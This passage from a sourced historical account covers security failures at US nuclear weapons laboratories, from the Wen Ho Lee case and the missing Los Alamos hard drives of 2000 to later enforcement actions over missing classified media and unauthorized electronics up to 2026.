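At first the FBI wanted Lee to keep his access to secrets so that he would not suspect anything. After the refusal, this reason no longer applied. On 12 August 1997, FBI Director Freeh told the deputy energy secretary that the investigation should no longer influence the decision about Lee's access. In October he repeated this to Energy Secretary Federico Peña. The Energy Department did nothing until December 1998.

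Lee could therefore still enter a vault with some 50,000 classified documents and use the classified computers of X Division. Officials at both agencies had mistakenly considered what he was working on instead of what he had access to. They were not watching him either. In March 1998 he asked the computer help desk how to log in from abroad, and then did so from Taiwan. He opened one of the archives containing classified files and transferred two unclassified files out of it. The FBI could not tell from the logs whether he, or someone using his password, had also taken classified files.

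The investigation barely progressed. For much of that time it was the lowest priority in the Albuquerque office's intelligence programme, and the office gave other work to two agents whom headquarters had sent specifically to help with it. After the refusal, headquarters took four months to send a new 15-step plan, and Albuquerque took almost 11 more months to reply.

Agents did carry out a sting in August 1998. An undercover agent phoned Lee, posing as a Chinese official. Lee agreed to meet him, then called back about ten minutes later to decline, mentioning the laboratory's rule on reporting such meetings. The next day he accepted a pager number. He told his wife about the calls, and word reached the department's security staff through a friend of hers. When they questioned Lee, he left out the pager number and the proposed meeting place.

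Lee's behavior during the sting could have been that of a guilty man or a nervous innocent one. The responsible unit at FBI headquarters thought the sting had failed, while Specter and Bellows thought its results strengthened the case for surveillance. In December, headquarters rejected a new request from Albuquerque without seriously raising it with the Justice Department.

### Polygraphs and dismissal

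On 23 December 1998, after Lee returned from another trip to Taiwan, the Energy Department had a contractor, Wackenhut, give him a polygraph test. The department also suspended his access, a step that was overdue. Edward Curran, its head of counterintelligence, denied any connection with the forthcoming Cox report, but Specter did not believe him. An FBI memorandum from five days earlier recorded that the department wanted to cut off Lee's access before the report came out.

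Wackenhut's examiner concluded that Lee was not being deceptive. On 22 January 1999, the day it received the polygraph charts, the FBI's Albuquerque office wrote that Lee did not appear to be the source of the W-88 leak. But afterwards neither the Energy Department's own quality reviewer nor the Defense Department's polygraph institute could reproduce the examiner's result. FBI examiners thought that Lee had failed, or that the test was at best inconclusive. Two outside experts who later reviewed the test for the Senate also found no basis for a pass, and blamed badly chosen questions.

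Lee failed an FBI polygraph test on 10 February that included questions about whether he had given weapon codes or W-88 information to any unauthorized person. How much a polygraph can prove is disputed, and this result is weak evidence of espionage. The first test harmed the investigation more, because agents relaxed when they thought Lee had passed. Lee later said the tapes were still in his office on the day of the first test.

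On 5 March Lee signed a form that let agents search his office. *The New York Times* was about to publish a long article on Chinese nuclear espionage at Los Alamos that did not name him. On 7 March the agents questioned him again. One reminded him of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the government executed in 1953 for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and said, "They electrocuted them, Wen Ho." Freeh later accepted that the remark was inappropriate. The laboratory dismissed Lee on 8 March, and the press learned his name the same day.

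Investigators did not find the one-page list in Lee's office of the files he had put on the open network until 23 March. Collingwood (2000), in *Statement of Assistant Director John E. Collingwood*, credited the FBI's "persistence" for the indictment that followed. This is generous, because agents discovered the copying by asking Lee for permission to look, which they could have done years earlier, though it would have alerted him. For almost three years they had tried to show that he had given one warhead's secrets to China, and had paid little attention to what he was doing with the secrets he had. That was much easier to find out, and it did not depend on a theory about who might be receiving them.

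The government widened the W-88 investigation to other sites and suspects in September 1999. It did not announce that Lee was apparently no longer a suspect in that leak.

### Fifty-nine counts and one plea

The indictment of 10 December 1999 contained 59 counts of mishandling classified information and none of espionage. Prosecutors persuaded the court to hold Lee without bail, arguing that the tapes were still missing, that a foreign intelligence service might snatch him, and that he could pass on a signal in a phrase as innocent as "Uncle Wen says hello". He spent 278 days in custody, where guards put him in shackles. Fox News' *Justice Department Releases Report on Wen Ho Lee Probe* describes the confinement as solitary.

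Specter took the danger from the tapes seriously, which made him more critical of Lee's detention. The government had known about the tapes since at least June, yet it had left Lee free for months and never sought to monitor his communications. On the day of the arrest, Lee's lawyer had also offered to have him explain what happened to the tapes and take a polygraph test about it. Specter wondered whether the harsh conditions of the detention were meant to force a confession.

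On 13 September 2000 the government accepted a similar offer. Lee pleaded guilty to one count, was sentenced to time served, and promised to explain under oath what had happened to the tapes. Freeh defended the agreement as the best chance of finding out. But twelve days earlier the government was still arguing that Lee was too dangerous to release.

Judge Parker told Lee, "I believe you were terribly wronged by being held in custody pretrial". He apologized for ordering the detention and said that the executive branch had led him astray. Lee's conviction for mishandling the files stood.

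### The dispute over ethnicity

Asian American civil rights groups argued that investigators had picked Lee because he was of Chinese descent, and that he was treated so harshly in detention for the same reason. Their most important witness was Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, who said publicly that federal investigators had singled Lee out because of his ethnicity.

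The Energy Department's first plan, from June 1995, seems to support him. It proposed to begin by identifying "US citizens, of Chinese heritage" who had worked on the design, and called this logical because Chinese intelligence preferred to recruit ethnic Chinese.

Bellows's team rejected the allegation. *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review* (Gehrke, 2001) reported this finding before the government released the review's full text. The team found that nobody had carried out this part of the plan. The investigators had instead collected names based on access to W-88 information, travel to China and contact with Chinese visitors. Of the 20 Livermore employees named in the inquiry's report, nine were born in the United States and eight in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong. Lee's name kept coming up because of his earlier contacts and the open FBI inquiry. In February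 1996, a Los Alamos official whose name the censors removed brought it up. The reviewers found this ironic, which suggests that the official was Vrooman.

This is good evidence that Lee did not become a suspect only because of his ethnicity, but weaker evidence that ethnicity played no part. In the facts it assembled for its surveillance request, the FBI claimed that China targeted ethnic Chinese abroad and encouraged them to visit the "homeland", then noted that the Lees had taken holidays in China. Ethnicity made an ordinary holiday look more suspicious. The criteria of travel and contact with visitors were also likely to pick up more Chinese Americans than other staff, even if nobody intended this.

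Bellows was assigned to review the investigation, and his findings on bias concern the choice of suspect, so they don't settle why the government held Lee as it did. Specter looked at both questions and found "absolutely no evidence" that ethnicity had affected the prosecution or the confinement, although he thought the government had overreached.

Lee also sued the government under the Privacy Act for leaking personal information about him to reporters. The case was settled in June 2006 for about $1.6 million. The government paid $895,000 towards his legal costs and taxes without admitting wrongdoing. Five news organizations, whose reporters had refused to name their sources, paid the other $750,000. No court ruled on whether his ethnicity had made him a suspect.

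## Missing hard drives and disks at Los Alamos, 2000 to 2004

In May 2000, while Wen Ho Lee was in jail awaiting trial, two members of an emergency team discovered that two hard drives containing weapon data were missing from a vault in the division where he had worked. After the drives turned up in June, Los Alamos began to track its disks more closely, and it reported more disks missing in 2003 and 2004. The last two had never existed, but their supposed loss helped persuade the director to shut down most of the laboratory.

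### Two drives in an emergency kit

The drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), which dates from 1974 and helps the FBI deal with nuclear terrorism. Its members come from the weapons laboratories and other sites, and must be ready to fly anywhere and disable a nuclear device. They carried their reference data on laptop drives about the size of a deck of cards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*, the drives held diagrams and other details of American, French, Russian and Chinese weapons.

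All the information on the drives was classified Secret rather than Top Secret. Baker and Hamilton accepted that Secret might be the right level for each document, but recommended encrypting large collections and classifying them by their combined sensitivity. The laboratory's director, John Browne, knew of no password on the drives and testified in the House Armed Services Committee's *Security Failures at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2000) that they would work in any compatible computer.

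It is unclear when the drives left the vault. The Los Angeles Times reported that someone had seen them during an inventory on 7 April. A few days later, according to Orr's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says*, Browne told senators that the FBI's likely date for the disappearance was 28 March, which conflicts with the reported sighting. The team's last full inventory was in January, according to Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives*, and Baker and Hamilton thought it quite possible that the drives had been missing since then.

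### From the fire to the photocopier

A controlled burn near Los Alamos went out of control on 7 May, and by that evening the fire threatened the town and the laboratory. At about 11 p.m. two NEST members got permission from the emergency operations centre to enter the vault and retrieve their kit, so that the team could still respond to a call while the laboratory was closed. They found the drives missing, put duplicates in the kit, locked the vault and took the kit to a secure place away from the fire, but did not call the centre back.

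The rules gave the team eight hours to report the loss. The fire shut the laboratory for two weeks, so the team could not search, but it could have reported the loss by telephone. Browne told the House Armed Services Committee that an investigation could have started during the fire. After the laboratory reopened, the team spent another week looking for the drives before telling management.

Some of their colleagues defended the delay to Baker and Hamilton. They argued that until 30 May the drives might have been at another laboratory for an exercise, so they were not yet truly "missing". Laboratory managers disagreed and said the duty to report began on 7 May. The managers had the better argument, because the department's manual required staff to report even a potential compromise immediately.

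Browne said he heard about the missing drives on the evening of 31 May, a day earlier than the date in the Baker and Hamilton review. A classified fax reached the department's headquarters at 5:18 p.m. on 1 June and sat in the operations centre overnight, apparently because the person on duty did not understand how serious it was. The department called the FBI around midday on 2 June.

Browne's staff conducted 200 interviews in 72 hours and searched every vault and office several times. On 5 June he asked the department to take over. Its investigators and the FBI interviewed more than 100 people and searched Livermore too, in case the drives had gone there after all. By 14 June the FBI was running a criminal investigation and giving polygraph tests, and the University of California had put six managers on paid leave, including Stephen Younger, who had testified against Lee six months earlier.

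On 16 June investigators found the drives behind a photocopier in a room down the hall from the vault. Others had already searched the room repeatedly. One official told the Los Angeles Times that whoever had the drives was probably too frightened to own up and had dropped them there. Eugene Habiger, a retired general and the department's "security czar", continued to blame human error. Senator Richard Shelby, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, worried that an insider was hiding what he or she had done with them. The earlier searches make it likely that someone put the drives back, although the searchers may have missed them, but they don't explain why the drives left the vault.

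The FBI recovered fingerprints, and a grand jury investigated. But in January 2002 the U.S. attorney's office closed the case without charging anyone, according to *Missing Computer Data at Los Alamos* (2002), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

Nobody has ruled out that someone copied the drives. Browne agreed at the House hearing that there was no way to tell. A Clinton administration official was more hopeful about forensic tests, but the government has published no conclusive result. Browne told senators that new security measures made copying at the laboratory impossible, though someone could have taken the drives home. His claim about copying at the laboratory seems too confident, because he was relying on new controls on file transfers, which would not have stopped a person with a laptop and a spare drive.

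### A vault without a log

According to press accounts, 26 NEST members could enter the vault unescorted, but Browne testified to the House Armed Services Committee that ten or eleven could. He said the access list had 83 names, and 26 of those people could open the daytime lock themselves. The team shared the vault with another programme, so some of the 26 probably worked on something else.

At night the vault had an alarm, and anyone opening it had to identify themselves to the guards. During the day a custodian sat there and checked who came in, but she recorded only visitors who needed an escort. When she went to lunch, she closed the door, which locked with a cipher lock that opened with a code and did not record who used it. Browne first told the committee that anyone who entered while she was away had to call the guards, but his security director corrected him.

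The keys to the kits hung on the wall inside. There were no cameras, because security specialists feared that an outsider could pick up the signals. The kits left the laboratory three or four times a year for exercises, and Browne knew of nobody outside the team who checked their contents when they came back.

Much of this was within the rules. Wells (2000), in *Nuclear Security*, testimony for the GAO, listed the controls on Secret documents that the department had required in 1988 and dropped in 1992:

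- a unique number for each document, with a record of how many copies existed
- a receipt whenever a document changed hands within a site
- the originator's approval before anyone made a copy
- an inventory every three years

In 1998 the department dropped similar controls for Top Secret documents. Officials told the GAO that they had wanted uniform rules across the government and that computers, copiers and fax machines had changed how people handled documents. Habiger traced the change for Secret material to a government-wide programme that took effect in May 1992.

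The old rules might not have kept the drives in the vault. An inventory every three years would probably have missed a disappearance of weeks or months, and the department had not required a sign-out sheet even in 1988. Receipts would have helped more by tying each drive to a named person. Browne thought people behave differently when their name is attached to a serial number. The relaxed rules therefore explain fairly well why nobody could say who had the drives, but they are a weaker explanation of why the drives left the vault.

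Baker and Hamilton were more sceptical about blaming the rules. They found no evidence linking the loss to any policy or to the lack of one, and noted that whoever removed the drives without accounting for them had broken existing procedures. Browne, too, said that some people might not have logged in as they should.

### Confused authority and fear of reporting

Baker and Hamilton interviewed dozens of people but deliberately avoided anyone who might have been involved. Their review therefore describes the conditions in which the drives went missing, but can't show what happened to them.

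The two reviewers found that almost everyone thought security was someone else's job. Some department officials responsible for NEST believed the laboratory was in charge of the team's security. The laboratory's managers thought the department was responsible, especially once it had a security czar. The laboratory's own security staff considered the team "special" and somehow exempt from normal supervision. The University of California's contract clearly made the university responsible, but a former chair of the committee that advised its president on the laboratories did not know this. The reviewers wanted a single line of responsibility from the head of the NNSA to each employee. They thought a czar outside that line would have responsibility for security without the authority.

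Their other main finding was that staff were afraid. By the summer of 2000 the Lee case, the fire and the search for the drives had, in their words, "devastated morale and productivity". Staff described crime-scene tape in their offices and colleagues who had taken out second mortgages to pay lawyers. One said that a few years earlier the department had encouraged people to report more security violations, and that when they did, officials "started coming after us". Another no longer intended to talk to security staff, but admitted that this was bad for security. A third suggested that if the government wanted the truth about the drives, it should offer an amnesty with a reasonable administrative punishment.

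These comments come from two discussions in August 2000, two months after the FBI arrived, so they are better evidence of the investigation's effects than of why two people kept quiet in May. The department's deputy secretary, T.J. Glauthier, saw that silence more simply, telling the House Armed Services Committee that anyone whose car had been stolen would have called the authorities at once.

The reviewers' general argument is still strong. The laboratory depended on staff to come forward about losses, since it had no log or inventory that would have revealed this one to anybody else. People who think an honest mistake could lead to prosecution have a reason to keep searching quietly instead of reporting the loss. Baker and Hamilton recommended dropping the "zero tolerance" policy on information security, though they still wanted the government to prosecute real crimes. Meanwhile, the laboratory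 had moved the two people who discovered the loss to jobs without access to classified information. They had broken the reporting rule, but their colleagues could easily have concluded that it was safer not to report a loss.

### More missing disks

After the drives reappeared, Los Alamos changed its vault combinations, shortened the access lists and began logging everyone who went in and out. It also started putting bar codes on high-density storage media. GAO reported in 2001 that the department had tightened its rules for Top Secret documents, although this would not have covered the drives, which were only Secret. By 2004 the department required an inventory of removable media containing Secret Restricted Data.

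A check at Los Alamos in 2000 showed that two obsolete floppy disks were not where a 1998 inventory had placed them. Staff later found them. In January 2002, POGO passed on a tip that weapon design data had gone missing at the laboratory's plutonium facility. POGO called the tip unconfirmed, and the GAO did not include it in its later examples of the laboratory's security lapses.

In late 2003 the laboratory lost track of ten classified disks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. GAO later described what is presumably the same case as a loss of nine items, discovered in November 2003 during a move to another building. The department concluded that someone had probably destroyed them before the move. In May 2004 an inventory revealed that another disk, due for destruction, was missing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Classified Disk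 Is Missing at Arms Lab*. Laboratory officials believed that someone had destroyed this disk too, without recording it, the Associated Press reported.

Sandia National Laboratories also announced, in *Sandia Labs searches for missing floppy disk* (2004), that it had failed to find a disk from a military organization during an inventory. Sandia's president praised the staff for reporting it immediately, which was closer to what Baker and Hamilton had wanted.

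### The halt of July 2004

On 7 July 2004 Los Alamos reported that two more classified disks were missing. The laboratory had between 30,000 and 40,000 such items at the time, according to Route Fifty's *Los Alamos security breach prompts crackdown* (2004). The new director, Peter Nanos, told employees that "if you can't keep track of classified materials, you can't work here".

A week later a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Classified work stopped at noon on 15 July, Hoffman (2004) reported for the Associated Press. The next day Nanos suspended everything except critical operations. On 23 July the department told all its sites to stop work with accountable removable media until they had counted them. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham had already said that Los Alamos lacked an effective system for tracking such media, according to AIP's *Abraham and Domenici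 on Los Alamos Investigation* (2004).

The search went so badly that officials began to wonder whether the disks had ever existed. By mid-August, news reports attributed the problem to a bar code mix-up, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos halts work in wake of apparent security breach* (2004). The laboratory kept looking. *Los Alamos Workers Axed* (2004) reported that the laboratory forced out five employees in September over the disks and unsafe practices.

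Deputy Energy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow made the explanation official in January 2005, writing in a memo quoted by The Spokesman-Review that staff had entered bar codes for disks they expected to create but never did. A separate FBI investigation supported this, according to CBS News' *'Missing' Nuke Disks Never Existed*. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) added that the employees responsible had later falsified inventory records to hide the error. No secrets were missing, but laboratory officials said the cover-up set the case apart from earlier ones. NNSA (2005) paid the university only $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million for the year because of weak control over classified material and even more serious safety problems.

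The actual cost of the halt is unknown because the laboratory did not set up accounting codes for it until January 2005. GAO could only compare estimates.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $121 million | Labour and other direct costs, based on managers' guesses about how much of each unit's work had stopped |
| Los Alamos, adjusted by GAO | About $155 million | The same, plus the support costs that the laboratory had left out |
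| NNSA | $370 million | An upper bound, which treats a whole unit as idle until all its work had resumed |
| Other department sites | $13.2 million | Their own figures for the separate halt in work with removable media |

The often-repeated figure of $370 million is clearly too high as an estimate of lost work. Los Alamos had classed 341 of its 384 activities as low risk, and all of these had permission to resume by 18 August. The last activities resumed in May 2005. The laboratory's own figure is probably too low, since it left out support costs and some of the time staff spent on safety and security reviews. The $13.2 million includes Pantex, Y-12 and other sites that are not national laboratories.

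The two disks were only part of the reason for the halt and its cost. Managers had been worried about safety for some time, and the reviews identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns. But the disks' reported disappearance was one of the two incidents that immediately preceded the halt, and the government took six months to say officially that they had never existed.

### Why a false loss looks like a real one

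A count alone cannot establish why a disk listed in the register is not on the shelf. A thief may have taken it, a colleague may have put it in the wrong safe, or someone may have shredded it and forgotten to record that. Someone may also have created the entry but never made the disk, as happened in July 2004.

A larger register produces more false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that for every 10,000 items staff enter one disk that does not exist. A register of 80,000 items, roughly what Los Alamos had before it began to cut back, would list about eight such disks. Investigators would have to treat each one as a lost nuclear secret until they could show that it had never existed.

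Showing otherwise is difficult, because the best evidence would be the records that turned out to be wrong. In the July 2004 case, investigators at least had a specific explanation of how the false entries arose. What happened to the 2003 disks is less clear. The conclusion that someone "likely" destroyed them may well be correct, but theft would also fit. The laboratory often failed to record what it destroyed, so the theft of a disk due for destruction could be mistaken for unrecorded destruction. There is no evidence that anyone stole them.

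False alarms also make real losses easier to dismiss. After several cases in which a missing disk was probably just a paperwork error, staff have good reason to assume that the next one is too. Even an innocent assumption of this kind can delay a report. In 2000, some employees thought it reasonable to check whether the drives were at another laboratory before reporting them missing.

An unreliable register can also omit a disk that exists. No inventory would have revealed Lee's tapes, because he made them himself and never registered them. Even a perfect register tracks only physical objects, so an inventory would not reveal that someone had copied a drive and returned it.

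### Computers without removable media

One way to reduce the number of items to count was "media-less" computing, in which scientists work at terminals without removable disks and the data stay on a server in a vault. The department had considered converting to this system in 2000. Brian's *Letter from POGO to DOE Secretary Bodman regarding unnecessary ongoing cybersecurity weaknesses* includes an internal presentation from that year on the plan. Her group, POGO, also wanted a rule that two people must approve any copy, and it argued that only a ban on carrying media in or out could stop an insider.

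After the losses of late 2003, Los Alamos moved data onto secure networks and destroyed the disks, cutting its stock from more than 80,000 pieces to about 35,000. During the halt it destroyed about 15,000 more. According to GAO, it put the remaining 20,000 into 20 central libraries run by security specialists, who counted them every day at first; the NNSA allowed weekly counts from February 2005. GAO later reported a total reduction from 87,000 items to 4,472 and listed it among the measures taken since June 2006, although much of it must have happened earlier. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) reported that the laboratory still had over 4,300 pieces.

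This was an improvement. At the same illustrative error rate, a register of 4,300 items would contain less than one false entry on average. A few specialists are also more likely to keep accurate records than hundreds of scientists with other priorities. With the data on a server, people would no longer have to enter a vault during an emergency like the 2000 fire to check what was there, except where a team such as NEST still had to carry its data into the field.

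But the laboratory had moved much of the risk onto the network, where a user can reach every file the system allows rather than only those on one disk. The GAO found in 2009 that Los Alamos had given users of its classified network access to more files than they needed and had not set up the necessary security controls on its classified systems, according to Nextgov's *Los Alamos National Lab again under fire for weak computer security* (2009). Removable media also remained a risk. As long as some classified computers had working ports, anyone with access could bring in a new, unregistered memory stick, as a contract employee did in 2006.

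## Classified files taken home or put on unapproved computers, 2006 to 2026

In October 2006, police answering a call at a mobile home in Los Alamos found classified papers from the laboratory and a memory stick holding classified files. A subcontractor had employed a woman to scan old classified documents into an electronic archive. She had printed some pages, copied others to the memory stick through an open port on a classified computer, and carried everything out. Wen Ho Lee, by contrast, had needed false labels and a colleague's tape drive for most of his copying. The woman's lawyer said she had wanted to catch up on work at home.

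That November, the department's inspector general reported that Los Alamos had left ports on classified computers enabled and racks of classified equipment unlocked. Some users also had access to classified computers they were not entitled to use. In several important areas, security policy was missing, inconsistent or ignored, and neither the laboratory nor federal officials had supervised the work closely enough.

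Los Alamos had spent the previous two years reducing the number of registered disks it held, but the memory stick was never registered. Printing is harder to stop than copying to a stick, because the employee's job gave her a good reason to handle the documents and a page printed for improper use looks the same as one printed for work.

The laboratory's controls did not detect the removal. The police discovered it by chance, which suggests that similar cases could have gone unnoticed, although one case is not enough to estimate how many. The laboratory also could not determine who had seen the material in a private home. Prosecutors did not accuse the woman of passing it to anyone, and she pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

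In 2007 the NNSA proposed fining the University of California $3 million, the largest penalty the department had ever assessed, according to GovTech's *Department of Energy Initiates Formal Enforcement Action in Los Alamos National Laboratory*. It also proposed a $300,000 fine for Los Alamos National Security, the consortium that had replaced the university as the lab's operating contractor. The university had stopped being the sole manager in May 2006, five months before the police found the files. But investigators blamed management failures under both contractors, and the university was also a member of the new consortium. The Energy Secretary separately ordered the consortium to fix specific weaknesses in physical and computer security by set dates, with possible penalties of up to $100,000 a day for each violation.

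### Secrets in email and slides

Most classified information on unapproved systems probably got there without anyone meaning to break a rule. A scientist might answer a colleague's question by ordinary email and include a detail that a classifier would have marked secret. Two facts that are unclassified separately can also be classified when they appear together, and email programs can't reliably detect this.

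According to Lobsenz in *DoE Raps Nuke Lab Operators On Errant Classified E-Mails*, the department counted 356 violations of its rules on classified data in 2007. It then warned the operators of all three weapons laboratories that they had not done enough to stop staff from sending sensitive information by insecure email. The count covers every kind of violation across the department, so it doesn't show how common the email incidents were.

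A single message can leave copies on the sender's computer, the mail server, each recipient's machine and the backups. Staff have to find and clean all of them and record that they did. Ruling out a compromise is harder if the message went to an outside account, because the laboratory may have no logs to check.

A case at the Nevada National Security Sites, which are not a national laboratory, involved several of these failures. The incident was an unauthorized disclosure in 2010, which the government did not describe publicly until 2014, in the Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation*. The notice lists four violations by the contractor: it failed to obtain a required classification review, processed classified information on unapproved systems without keeping proper records of the clean-up, conducted an inadequate inquiry, and failed to protect the information. All four were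 at Severity Level II, the middle of three levels. *NNSA Proposes $110,000 Fine for Security Incident at Nevada National Security Site* (Jacobson, 2014) reports that the NNSA halved a possible $220,000 fine because of the corrective actions.

At Sandia the information was more sensitive and the error lasted much longer. In 2012 the laboratory found classified information in 13 slides of an employee's presentation. The violations dated back to 1997. According to *Sandia Fined Over $577K For Unauthorized Disclosure of Classified Information* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015), the information included Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information, a category for secret data on how the components of a nuclear weapon work or are designed.

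The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2015) cited Sandia for six violations, four of them at Level I, the most serious. The violations included missing classification reviews, improper disclosure, the use of unapproved systems and an inadequate inquiry. The final notice of July 2015 kept the proposed penalty of $577,500. The government cited Sandia for actually disclosing classified information, not just for putting it at risk, though this does not mean a foreign government obtained it.

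The Sandia case shows how important the first classification review is. Once a slide has passed as unclassified, each person who reuses it may assume that someone else has checked it.

In May 2018 the Department of Energy (2018) sent Sandia's contractor an enforcement letter, a formal warning without a fine, because staff had used electronic test equipment for classified work and then failed to mark, wipe or store it properly. Such equipment is easy to overlook because it can keep data in its memory, though people may not think of it as a computer. In 2021 the contractor reached a settlement over classified information on unapproved systems. The Department of Energy called the disclosure in that case only "potential", so the public record does not establish whether an unauthorized person saw the information.

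### Classified items that nobody could find

Los Alamos also received a notice in May 2015 for losing an item containing Secret weapon data. According to its records, it had shipped the item to the Nevada site in 2007. *NNSA Fines LANL for Violations of Classification Policies* (Bradley, 2015) reports that in December 2012 some Los Alamos employees working in Nevada noticed inconsistencies in the paperwork. The NNSA concluded that the item had never left for Nevada, according to the Associated Press (2015).

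For five years, the false shipping record gave Los Alamos a reason not to look for the item. The missing item was real, so the error was in some ways the reverse of the one in 2004, when a register listed two disks that never existed.

The laboratory's internal investigators concluded that someone had probably destroyed the item, though they found no record of the destruction. The laboratory had reached the same conclusion about earlier missing disks. This time the department rejected the explanation. Its investigators found many factual errors in the laboratory's inquiry and wrote that "the probability of undetected removal cannot be regarded as 'low'", according to Truthout's *Nuclear Weapons Labs Hit With Sizable Fines for New Security Violations*.

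The department was right to be strict about this. The item was due for disposal, so destruction is quite plausible, but theft would also fit the missing paperwork, as with the disks lost in 2003. The government therefore treated the case as a loss of control and a possible compromise. The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2015) on Los Alamos lists two Level I violations and one Level II violation and proposes a penalty of $247,500. The final penalty in July was $192,500.

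Sandia lost more items a few years later but paid no fine. They were "visually classified", meaning that a person could learn something secret just by looking at them. All were classified only Confidential, but they also contained Restricted Data. In a letter to the laboratory's director, the Department of Energy (2022) described three incidents at the centre that develops and produces components:

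- In February 2019 one group found that its tracking system listed five items that were not in the vault. It stopped work there and searched, but never found them.
- In April 2020 a second group could not find 12 items. Staff had counted them in March 2017 and June 2018, but the group could not show that anyone had counted them in the 22 months after that. The inquiry suggested that the cause was either a mistake in the records or an accidental trip to the waste bin.
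- In September 2020 an employee found an item on the ground in a car park inside a security area. Estimates of how long it had been there ranged from months to years.

The item in the car park belonged to the first group but was not one of its five missing items. Apparently nobody had reported it missing. It had "most likely" fallen out of a desk as someone moved the desk out of the vault. Until the first loss, the group had let staff keep such items in their desks.

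The group's remedies included changing the overhead lighting and the colour of the floor matting, and covering the sink drains, which suggests that some of the items were very small. It also introduced blind counts, in which the person counting does not know how many items there should be. This is sensible, because someone who expects 12 items may write down 12 without looking carefully. The second group agreed to count only samples. The department recommended that it also keep classified waste until after each count, so that staff could search it for anything missing.

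After each of the first two incidents, the department had decided not to act because of their "relatively low security significance". It began to look into all three only after the item was found in the car park. Seventeen items were still missing, so nobody could rule out that an unauthorized person had them. The lower classification probably explains much of the difference from Los Alamos, where the government imposed a fine over one missing item.

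### Phones, televisions and coffee makers

An electronic device in a secure room creates a different risk, because classified information can leak without anyone copying a file. A phone can record a conversation or photograph a screen. A television or laptop with a microphone and a wireless connection could also record and transmit conversations if an attacker controlled it.

Sandia's contractor received a notice in December 2022 over unauthorized electronics that people had brought into security areas, according to the Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2022). The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2022) cited three Level II violations and proposed a penalty of $205,000. The contractor had not assessed its own security thoroughly, had conducted inadequate inquiries, and had not protected classified information well enough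 to prevent disclosure. The agency did not state in this summary whether any disclosure had occurred.

In October 2023 Sandia's contractor received an enforcement letter about unclassified systems with prohibited technologies in security areas. In March 2024 the department announced an investigation into a Bluetooth device that someone had taken into one of the lab's Limited Areas, which are security areas where staff may do classified work.

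Los Alamos and Livermore had repeated incidents as well, but received only letters. In October 2024 the Department of Energy (2024) wrote to Los Alamos about phones, earbuds with microphones and coffee makers with Bluetooth. The laboratory's instructions for approving a device were unclear and incomplete, including those for disabling microphones, cameras and wireless connections. The laboratory's own analysis in May 2023 had identified human error as the root cause, and the department recommended a more rigorous method of analysis. Human error is a poor explanation for repeated incidents, because managers can't use it to work out which instruction or sign to change.

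The department also described how Los Alamos checked a phone after an incident. A security employee first asked the owner whether any classified work or conversation had taken place nearby. With the owner's permission, the employee then looked for photographs or an active call from the time the phone was in the room. If the employee found nothing, the inquiry ended. No technical specialist took part, and the laboratory had no procedure for confiscating a phone that contained classified information.

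Looking through a phone's photographs and calls could catch a careless photograph, but it was of little use against anything more serious, because the owner could lie, delete the evidence or be unaware of spyware on the phone. Most of these phones were probably harmless, but the check could not rule out compromise. The department advised the laboratory to question other people who knew the area and to involve specialists.

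Livermore had tried to make its rules less burdensome by dividing secure parts of its buildings into five kinds of space, some of which allowed phones and laptops. The Department of Energy (2025) found that the signs and maps for these spaces were often wrong about where people used or discussed classified information, so an employee could follow a sign and still break the rules. The department wrote that these errors had contributed to an increase in incidents.

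Livermore's analyses of individual incidents were generally thorough, but one wrongly described an incident as "isolated", so the laboratory did not apply its lessons elsewhere. In some corrective actions, the laboratory only "requested" or "recommended" a change. The department imposed no penalty and noted that Livermore was already improving its maps. Livermore and Los Alamos were considering equipment that detects forbidden devices.

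### The Santa Barbara case

The Special Technologies Laboratory in Santa Barbara is an outpost of the Nevada sites, not a national laboratory. Mission Support and Test Services runs both the laboratory and the Nevada sites. According to *Santa Barbara Nuclear Lab Cited for Major Security Failure* (Hayden, 2026), the laboratory develops testing and measurement technology for nuclear weapons and ways to detect foreign weapons programmes.

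In March 2024 the contractor discovered that people there had processed classified information on unapproved systems. The Department of Energy (2025) set out what happened next in a letter to the contractor's president:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The contractor discovers the incident |
| 5 August 2024 | It reports in the department's incident database that it has closed the case |
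| February 2025 | It reports the closure to the department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence |
| 10–12 June 2025 | Enforcement officials visit the laboratory to establish the facts |
| 10 September 2025 | The department announces a formal investigation |

On 16 October 2026 the NNSA issued a preliminary notice of violation with a proposed penalty of $196,350. This was 31 months after the discovery. The enforcement office had decided in September 2025 that it needed no further visits or interviews, so the last 13 months were spent reviewing documents, reaching a decision and preparing the notice.

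The contractor told the counterintelligence office in February 2025 that it had closed the case. The office may already have known about the incident, and the report to it is not evidence that a foreign spy was involved. The laboratory studies foreign weapons programmes, so the case may have involved intelligence information, but the department has not said so.

The notice cites one violation at Level I, two at Level II and one at Level III. Level I covers violations that harmed national security or had a high potential to do so, so the rating alone does not establish that any harm occurred. Hayden reported that officials had not publicly identified the information or confirmed whether anyone had gained unauthorized access, so outsiders cannot tell whether a serious disclosure occurred.

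The contractor could contest the findings or ask for a smaller penalty. Under the Department of Energy's rules for these cases (10 C.F.R. Part 824), it had 30 days from receiving the notice to reply, unless officials extended the deadline. A contractor that does not reply loses its right to appeal, and the preliminary notice becomes a final order.

The department opened another investigation on 29 July 2026, at Pantex, the Texas warhead plant, which is not a national laboratory either. The plant's contractor had found a classified desktop computer unattended and improperly protected in November 2025, and closed the incident in February 2026. In a letter, the Department of Energy (2026) told the contractor to expect a site visit and interviews. Opening an investigation does not mean the department has found that the contractor broke the rules, and the letter does not mention any unauthorized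 access to the computer.

### How to read the notices

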